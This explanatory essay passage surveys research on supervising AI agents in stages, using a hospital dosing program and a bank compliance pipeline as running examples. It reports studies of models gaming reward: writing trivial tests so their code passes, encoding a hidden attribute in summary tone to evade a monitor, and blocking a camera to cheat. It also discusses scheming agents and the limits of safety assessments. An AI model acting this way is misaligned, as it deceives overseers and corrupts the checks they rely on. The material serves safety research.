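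Sun and colleagues also added the system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. The system reviewed the plan, any later changes to it, and the conclusions, so it checked several stages of the work instead of splitting one question into parts. In one task, the plan didn't specify whether to favour accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases found), and the system prompted Codex to ask the user. In another, it traced an apparent improvement to training data that included material from the validation set, which should have been kept separate. Codex disclosed none of the five problems without the system. The paper reports no controlled test of whether the system helps people catch more errors.

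At the hospital, this kind of monitor could point out that the dosing program rounds to the nearest tablet, though rounding isn't in the specification. The pharmacist would then know to test a dose near the maximum. The monitor would be less likely to reveal the missing kidney adjustment, because there would be nothing for it to cite.

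## Training models on approval of each step

Using a checker only to accept or reject work leaves the agent that produced it unchanged. Developers can also use the checker's verdicts as training rewards, as in debate and recursive reward modelling, which changes the agent in whatever way earns better verdicts. The agent can learn to exploit a reviewer's blind spots. If its reward for an early stage depends on the final result, it can also learn to make the later checks easier to pass.

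Suppose the hospital trains the agent that writes specifications, and rewards it whenever the finished program passes its audit. A program with fewer requirements passes more often. Over thousands of practice projects, training would favour specifications that leave out awkward cases, such as missing patient weights and premature babies. This can happen without the agent intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour tends to come before a high reward.

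### Process and outcome supervision

Outcome supervision gives a model feedback only on its final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. For the dosing program, the outcome might be the share of test patients who get the right dose. Process supervision would mean separate verdicts on the specification, the design and each component, from somebody able to judge them. Those verdicts can be harder to get than a measurement of the outcome. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that a developer can reward a chip layout for its measured power use and area, but only an expert can judge the decisions behind it.

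Their experiment compared the two kinds of supervision by having a language model solve school mathematics problems in written steps. One version of the model learned from final answers alone, and another learned to imitate complete human solutions. Each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or by a reward model's scores. People then checked the reasoning behind correct answers for mistakes.

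| Model learned from | Solution picked by | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

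The kind of supervision had little effect on the answers but a large effect on the reasoning. One solution used the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" to reach the right number of face masks. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the last column is approximate.

A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well as one trained on steps. Its scores matched human judgements of the steps more often than they matched the final-answer labels it was trained on (85% against 77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other kinds of work, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as the short specification does.

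OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model and harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and trained a step-level reward model to predict the labels. The model scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, so a solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, would score about 0.60. By picking the highest-scoring solution, the system solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On questions from recent exams, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

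The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical data. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. They called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But their reward model only chose among finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the scores, so it could not learn to inflate them.

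### What became of step-level rewards

Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so later researchers looked for automatic substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the main ones. Math-Shepherd has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often the model reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from machine-checked proofs in Lean and uses them to train a judge of proofs written in ordinary prose.

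Math-Shepherd's labels are easy to produce, but they still depend on the outcome, since a step counts as good if it tends to lead to a good result. This dependence is hard to avoid for AI agents, which take actions instead of writing equations. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and that researchers estimate this from what eventually happens. By that standard, leaving premature babies out of the specification counts as a good step.

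Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model directly on step-level scores, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. They used very hard competition problems, and the model earned scores above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of them. The low accuracy is unsurprising for such a small model, but the scores should have stayed low too. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the rise in scores to style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning, and another encouraged very short text that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing.

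In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained only on step-level scores learned to write a single step and stop. A variant put the whole solution into one long step. A hospital could have the same problem if it let an agent decide where each stage ends, because the agent could merge the design and the code into a single document that nobody can check properly. People should therefore set the boundaries between stages themselves.

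*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* concludes that a learned judge of steps can be gamed like any other learned judge, and proposes checking each step with ordinary programs instead. This works for properties that a program can test, such as whether a component returns a number in the right format, but not for judging whether a specification covers the right patients.

### MONA's reward rule

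Even with better judges, a model would still have an incentive to use earlier steps to make later checks easier to pass, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), proposes changing how each step is rewarded.

Let *r*ₜ be the reward an agent receives at step *t*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

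*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains it to choose the action that maximises

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

where *A*ₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help the rest of the task. The agent still learns to take useful preparatory steps, but only those whose use the overseer can foresee. It earns nothing from the effects an action turns out to have later. Uesato and colleagues had already made the underlying argument in 2022. An assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction may steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy, and one rewarded for each action separately gains nothing by doing so.

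Suppose an agent writes tests for the dose calculator and then writes the code, and the hospital scores the code by the share of those tests it passes. The table uses invented scores and γ = 1. It weights the tests a tenth as much as the code, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their experiment.

| Tests | Approval of the tests | Score for the code | Total in ordinary training | What MONA compares |
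|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.03 + 1.0 = 1.03 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training reinforces writing the trivial tests even though the overseer has marked them down, because they raise the code's score by more than they lower the score for the tests. Under MONA, the code's score affects only how the agent learns to write code.

MONA does not stop an agent from exploiting a single check. The agent could write code that looks up each expected answer in the tests and returns it, or learn to make poor tests look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues expect such tricks to be easier to detect than plans spread over several steps, and advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

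### An agent that wrote its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fairly small language model. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten tests, and another model scored them on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. The first model then wrote code and earned a reward for passing its own tests, with a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They ran ordinary training and MONA ten times each, using the same step rewards for both.

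Both versions improved at first. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary version's tests were already narrower than the MONA version's. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA version also tested whole sentences and a text made of spaces. After about 500 steps, the ordinary version was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The tests were all correct and the code passed them, but only the MONA version wrote code that sorted the list.

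Ordinary training produced the higher measured reward, but MONA's code did much better on tests that neither version had seen. Since both versions received the same verdicts on each step, process supervision alone did not prevent the cheating. The cheating depended on whether the reward for the code also trained the writing of the tests.

The scoring ignored coverage, so MONA didn't reward the model for writing thorough tests either. The model probably kept writing varied tests because it already tended to and nothing rewarded it for stopping. A hospital couldn't rely on such a tendency in an agent that writes specifications, so the pharmacist's approval would need to depend on completeness as well as correctness.

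### A hidden message in a summary

A second experiment shows how an agent can exploit a handoff. The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision perfectly, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

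Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor did not detect this. The model's decisions were more accurate than income and expenses alone would allow, and changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced its performance. The MONA version reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

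The researchers then replaced the approval with a forecast, which they made by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model, letting it decide, and using the outcome. The hidden message returned, even under MONA's rule, because the summariser learned what tone would influence the fixed model's decision. Using separate models for separate stages is therefore not enough if the first model's reward depends on what the second one does. The finding also counts against using labels like Math-Shepherd's as a source of approval, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out.

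If the audit reveals that the specification omitted kidney disease, the hospital therefore shouldn't use that result to penalize the agent that wrote the specification. But the pharmacist can check whether the next specification covers kidney disease, and approve or reject it on that basis. Some information about outcomes still reaches the agent this way, but only after a person has understood it and used it to judge the agent's work.

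### Can the system surpass its approver?

An overseer can approve only of steps whose value they can see. Suppose the design agent proposes that the dosing program record every intermediate amount it calculates. This adds work now and helps only at the audit, when the record helps trace the source of a wrong dose. If the pharmacist doesn't see the point and withholds approval, the agent learns to stop proposing it, whereas with ordinary training it might have learned that the record is useful. Critics could conclude that MONA limits a system to its approver's level of ability.

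Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA has a drawback. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning this move, because no overseer would have approved it.

They also argue that the limit is higher than it seems, because judging a plan is usually easier than producing one. They support this partly with a proof. If the overseer scores each step by how well an expert could finish the task from there, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring step will do at least as well as the expert. It can do better, because it may find first steps the expert would never have thought of. But the proof assumes that the scores are accurate, and a pharmacist's guess about a half-finished program may not be.

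The overseer can get help from a research team, a prediction market, or methods such as debate and iterated amplification. This raises the limit, but it could also lead the overseer to reward a trick without knowing about it. In the loan experiment, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would then reward the agent based on that forecast. The agent could also explain its proposal, which would solve the problem of the intermediate amounts, but it may then learn to write persuasive explanations for bad steps.

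So a system trained this way can exceed what its approver could do, but it can't learn to rely on plans whose merit the approver can't recognise. For children's drug doses that seems an acceptable limit, since a hospital shouldn't use a method that none of its experts can follow. Developers competing to build the most capable system have less reason to accept it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, and suggest better monitoring first. They designed it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

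The main follow-up so far, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), is a small study. It used a third environment from the original work, in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. In the original data, agents cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA, which produced the intended behaviour in 99.9% of runs. Those results used perfect approval, calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval from a trained model, which is closer to what a real overseer could offer. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

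Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so most of the failure may come from too little training. Agents that can hardly push a box into a hole have also had little opportunity to learn to cheat. Heath's approval model learned partly from examples of cheating, but MONA is supposed to prevent cheating even when nobody can recognise it. It is still unclear whether approval from an imperfect overseer can produce an agent that is both capable and honest.

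### Written reasoning and the product of a stage

The steps in the mathematics experiments were lines of one model's written reasoning, which relate to what follows differently than a written specification or design does. Uesato and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent the process inside it, so the model can write one argument and reach its answer in another way.

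Reading a model's reasoning can still reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect this on hard tasks. In the design of nearly all leading language models, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the written text, because the model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results.

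What counts as "sufficiently long" depends on the model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working. A supervisor who depends on reading the reasoning may therefore see less of it with each new model.

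Checking in stages depends less on this, because each stage has to use what the previous one produced. If the approved design says that the entry form sends kilograms, and a separate agent writes the form from that design, the statement affects the code regardless of how the designer arrived at it. The checker at the next gate can also compare the code with the design, whereas nobody can compare a model's written reasoning with what went on inside it.

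This advantage disappears if the next agent has another source of instructions. A model that writes both the design and the code in one conversation can produce a design that satisfies the pharmacist and then write the code it had already planned. The agent that writes the code should therefore start in a new conversation and receive only the approved design from the designer. Even then, the loan summaries show that an approved document can carry more than its plain meaning. The hospital could have a different model reword the design and pass on only the reworded version. This should remove many signals hidden in tone, but the pharmacist would then have to check that the new version still uses kilograms.

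## Putting the parts back together: a bank's compliance pipeline and an AI safety assessment

The loan summaries carried a hidden message to the next agent. A summary can also do harm by leaving something out. Every agent can then do its own job correctly while the system as a whole reaches the wrong decision. Researchers have measured this in simulated bank compliance work. AI safety research has a related problem, because many sound papers can support a false conclusion.

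### Three ways to handle a compliance case

Banks must establish who their customers are and where their money comes from, and they must escalate some cases for closer review. Li and Wang (August 2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, had AI agents handle such cases in a simulated bank. They wrote five scenarios, and a program produced 100 variants by changing details such as countries, amounts and ownership shares. Some changes reverse the right answer, such as lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24%. An ordinary program checked the agents' actions against ten policy rules. An agent that escalated every case would not have scored well, because some scenarios forbid escalation.

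The agents worked in one of three arrangements:

- A single agent handled the case from first contact to final decision.
- In a three-stage pipeline, one agent talked to the customer, a second did research and a third decided. The second and third saw only a summary from the stage before.
- An orchestrator assigned work to subagents with limited tools. It saw their written reports but not what they had seen or done.

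All three used the same tools and the same policy manual. Li and Wang counted how often a fact that mattered under the policy was lost before it reached the agent that had to act on it. They define a fact's distance as the number of handoffs it has to cross to reach that agent. The table covers the scenarios where that distance is two in the divided arrangements, and counts only facts that an agent had discovered.

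| Arrangement | Facts lost, Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | Facts lost, gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Three-stage pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros are only a baseline, because it made no handoffs. With Qwen, the orchestrator's subagents asked more targeted questions and discovered relevant facts in 27 of 100 cases, compared with 16 for the single agent. But 22 of those 27 facts were lost in the handoffs, which left the orchestrator with five.

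### A customer who shares a politician's name

In one scenario, the customer's name matches an entry on a list of politically exposed persons, whose public positions make them a higher corruption risk. The customer's date of birth and nationality differ from those in the entry. Under the bank's policy, a documented mismatch on both points clears the customer, and the agent must not escalate the case.

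Suppose a subagent finds both differences but reports only that the name matched. The orchestrator can't see the search results or the conversation with the customer. To it, the match looks unresolved, so it escalates the case, and an innocent customer comes under suspicion. Anyone who checked the orchestrator's decision against the report would approve it. With Qwen in this arrangement, the agents found the mismatch in 16 of 25 cases and lost it in 14 of those 16.

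In another scenario, the missing fact is a reason to escalate the case: the customer's company has a hidden owner whom the bank needs to screen. The agents discovered the relevant facts in 10 of 25 cases and lost them in eight of those. When the facts are lost, nobody screens the owner and the case isn't escalated. A bank can't fix the problem by telling the last agent to be more cautious, because that would add to the false alarms.

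These results have serious limits. The 22 losses out of 26 all come from these two scenarios. The researchers detected losses by searching handoffs for set terms, so they may have counted some facts as lost that were passed on in other words. gpt-4.1-mini had only one loss in each divided arrangement, which is too few to show that dividing the work did any harm. Both models are well behind the best current models.

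Across all the arrangements, the agents completed the task, broke no critical rule and escalated correctly in only 8 of 596 cases. Between 37 and 54 of the roughly 100 cases in each group ended early under a limit of 25 steps. The experiment therefore shows how a handoff can lose a fact, but it doesn't show that a bank would get better decisions from a single agent.

Similar losses occur when agents build software. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator failed to pass on required details of a program's input and output format in 29 of 292 builds. Most of these were builds of a compliance-review tool, for which the affected programs scored 0.18 on average and the rest 0.44. The benchmark measures only this kind of omission because a program can detect it by checking whether a field name appears in the code. The orchestrator probably also lost information that the benchmark didn't measure.

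### Handoffs with required contents

Li and Wang suggest defining what a summary must contain, but didn't test this. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to it with invented office tasks. In these tasks, a reviewer correctly finds that some action has to wait, for example because nobody has approved sending a document outside the company. The handoff still mentions the missing approval, but describes it as a formality. The next agent reads this and sends the document.

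The researchers ran 64 handoffs, most of which had weakened the original finding, with two executor agents each. The executors chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The researchers then added four fields to the same handoffs, stating that the work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. With all four fields, the executors chose no forbidden actions. The instruction to stop mattered most. With only the other three fields, the executors chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs.

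This is good evidence that a clear instruction survives a handoff better than a caveat. But the researchers filled in the fields from the correct record, whereas a working system would need an agent to do it. They had also told the executors that caveats alone don't block an action, which probably raised the 85.2%.

The accuracy of the fields matters a great deal. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that summarised conversations containing both useful facts and limits on who could learn them. In 25-word summaries, GPT-5-mini scored 0.997 out of 1 for preserving the facts but only 0.69 for preserving the limits. A summary might say that someone is busy on Tuesday because of a medical appointment but omit the request to keep the appointment private. When the next agent was given a correct list of who could see each fact, it revealed nothing it shouldn't in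 48 tests. It leaked information in 11 tests when 30% of the entries were wrong, and in 44 when the permissions were reversed.

For the children's dosing program, the hospital could require every handoff to state the unit of weight and list any patients who need a different dose from others of the same weight. Stating the unit would make the pounds error easy to spot. The list would force somebody to think about exceptions such as kidney disease, although an agent that knew of no exceptions could still write "none".

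### Rules that no single agent has worked out

Required fields work for information that the writer recognises as important, but sometimes nobody has recognised its importance yet. Liu (2026) studied this problem in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, using 56 small games whose rules the players had to discover. Each game's designer could state all its rules in a 300-character note, and models that received the note nearly always did well.

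Liu compared one agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one round each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models tested learned less in the chain. For four models, including GPT-6 Astra, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds. For the other two, the eighth agent did only as well as the single agent had after two and a half or three rounds.

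A new agent that received the complete record did as well as one that had played every round, so changing agents did not cause the loss. The length limit explained only part of it. For the stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, its chain averaged 1.65 points out of 5, compared with 4.24 for the single agent. The chain's average rose to 3.47 when each writer could consult the record of all earlier rounds, with summaries of the same length. Asking for a structured list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't help.

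Li and Wang found much smaller losses with their better model, which suggests that progress in AI may solve the problem. Liu's results make this less likely for knowledge that agents have to work out themselves. The strongest models had small losses in easy games but large ones in games they could only just learn. The games are artificial, so losses may be much larger or smaller in real work.

Suppose three agents test the dosing program one after another. Each finds one child whose dose looks slightly high, decides it is within normal variation and leaves it out of its summary. All three children have kidney disease, but no agent sees the three results together. An auditor could find the pattern in the complete test record but not in the last summary alone.

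This is a reason to keep the full record and give it to the checkers. The hospital can still give the coding agent only the approved design, because the agent doesn't need the same information as the person or system that checks its code. This restriction helps prevent the designer from passing hidden instructions to the agent.

### Tiered review of medical cases

Dividing work among agents can also improve the result. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a system modelled on how a hospital case may pass from a nurse to a physician to a specialist. One AI agent works out what expertise a case needs and assigns other agents to up to three tiers. The first tier assesses the risk and can escalate the case to the second, which can escalate it to the third. A final agent weighs all the opinions and decides.

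Using Gemini 2.0 Flash, the researchers compared this system with single agents and with other groups of agents on five tests of medical safety. The tiered system scored best on four. Its largest gain was on risky medical requests, where it responded appropriately 58.3% of the time, compared with 50.1% for the next best method. The other three gains were between 0.5 and 3.4 points, and the smaller ones could easily be due to variation between runs. The system also cost about six times as much per case as asking the model once.

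Removing the first tier's agents lowered safety more than removing those of any other tier, and putting the strongest models in that tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier. This makes sense because the first tier influences whether any other tier examines the case.

The researchers also tested the system on 20 cases that required deciding which treatment or patient came first. It got eight right on its own and 12 with a doctor's feedback, which corrected four mistakes and introduced none. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate. Six doctors who rated the system's work disagreed almost completely about how well it handled the safety risks, so even expert approval of its assessments is hard to interpret.

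In this system, unlike the bank's pipeline, every tier sees the original case as well as the earlier opinions. If the first agent fails to mention a patient's kidney disease, the second can still find it in the case description. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, but the medical researchers didn't test a version that withheld the original case from later tiers. Their result is also harder to apply to 20,000 lines of code, which each new reviewer can't simply reread like a short case description. Rereading also doesn't help if all the agents make the same mistake, a risk the researchers acknowledge for agents built on the same model.

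### A misleading safety assessment without sabotage

Reviewers sometimes have the complete record and still can't tell what it means. This is a large part of the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe in their May 2026 paper on using AI agents for alignment research.

The plan under examination starts with an agent that people have confirmed is not scheming, meaning that it doesn't covertly pursue a goal of its own. Copies of this agent work with human researchers to study a more capable successor. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the successor, and it helps to assess the next one. The agents' share of the work grows with each generation, until they write most of the assessments.

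A scheming agent could sabotage this research. Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside and argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Reviewers may miss errors in individual papers, and people or agents may combine correct papers in the wrong way.

### Subtasks that still need contested judgement

The first kind of error comes from what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, almost anyone can say whether a picture contains a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgement of the answer is systematically wrong.

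Alignment research has many such tasks because nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous system to see whether it does harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave). Someone must then judge how much can be inferred about the new system from the results.

Suppose researchers train a small model to lie about its goals, and their lie detector catches it in 95 of 100 conversations. One expert expects the detector to work on the new agent, because lying should look similar inside any language model. Another expects it to fail, because a model that learned to lie by itself may lie differently from one that researchers taught to lie. Both accept the experiment's result but disagree about whether it is relevant to the new agent. Somebody still has to answer that question after the safety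 assessment is split into smaller ones.

Tasks that look well defined also involve judgement. An agent searching for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret an unclear log and what to report. It can also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to check for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested.

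Scientists have often shared mistaken beliefs. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 exposed the error. In alignment research, the first clear sign of a shared error might be the behaviour of a dangerous system that developers have already deployed.

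Joe Carlsmith was more hopeful about at least part of this research in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thought experimental alignment work resembled normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. The disagreement is largely about whether errors will be found in time. Developers can learn from failures that do little damage, as engineers have learned from bridges that fell. This works less well if the first serious failure is too large to recover from, or if methods that worked on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones.

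### Ten papers that share one assumption

The second kind of error can occur even when every paper is correct about what it measured. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, an error in that theory weakens all of them.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much this matters. Suppose that before seeing any evidence, researchers think the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming agent passes one time in three. The tests work only if scheming agents behave the same way when they suspect a test. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case a scheming agent passes every test.

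Let *n* be the number of tests and *a* the chance that the assumption is false. A scheming agent then passes all the tests with probability

*s* = (1 − *a*) × (1/3)ⁿ + *a*

and an agent that has passed them all is scheming with probability *s* / (1 + *s*). Researchers who overlook the assumption are in effect setting *a* to zero.

| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if researchers overlook the assumption | Chance of scheming if *a* is 10% |
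|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9.1% |

After ten papers, the researchers believe the risk is about 1 in 59,000, but it is really about 1 in 11. Ninety more papers of the same kind would make almost no difference, whereas one study that examined the assumption itself and reduced the doubt about it from 10% to 2% would lower the risk to about 2%. The hospital would be in the same position if ten teams tested the dosing program on thousands of children who all had healthy kidneys.

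The example is easy because it has one shared assumption with a known probability. In practice, such an assumption may go unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that errors can also be correlated because the agents have the same training, the reviewers have the same biases or the studies use the same methods. These correlations may change suddenly. If a new agent learns to influence its own training, every paper that treated this as impossible becomes unreliable at the same time.

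AI agents make the problem worse because they can produce far more papers than people can compare. An agent could select a few for people to read, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement of which papers are important.

A similar problem can arise between training and evaluation. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that do long tasks, warns that developers may train and evaluate agents using the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent learns the wrong thing and still scores well.

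### Proposed remedies and replies

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two main ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope the skill carries over. This requires a way to predict when it will carry over, because nobody can mark the agent's answers on the real task. The other is to improve the supervision, for example by training the judges, having experts revise their opinions in structured rounds, or developing decomposition and debate methods that can handle correlated uncertainty.

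Engineers who write safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, can already do part of this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which uncertain claims depend on which others, with probabilities attached. For the ten papers, the diagram would include the shared assumption once and link it to every test, which would give the 9.1% instead of the 0.002%. This works only if somebody knows to include the assumption.

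A more unusual proposal is "compactification". An agent would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that keep as much of its information as possible. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would determine the first agent's score. People would have much less to read and fewer correlations to trace. But the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, whether or not they are true. If all the papers share a false assumption, even a perfect summary of them will lead to the same false conclusion.

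Bowkis and colleagues also suggest experiments whose answers the researchers already know. Agents could continue research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, and researchers could compare the agents' conclusions with what people found. In another test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help. This would show which errors each kind of review misses. These are plans, and the paper reports no results from them.

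In an online discussion of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, one reader proposed marking the assumptions and datasets that different lines of research share. If three projects used the same dataset and it turned out to be faulty, reviewers would know at once that all three were in doubt. The reader also suggested pairing each research agent with a "falsifier", a second agent that tries to prove it wrong. Marking would take little effort but, like Ma's blueprints, would leave out any assumption that nobody had noticed. A falsifier might find some of these, especially if it is a different model and is assigned to attack what the papers share instead of checking them one at a time.
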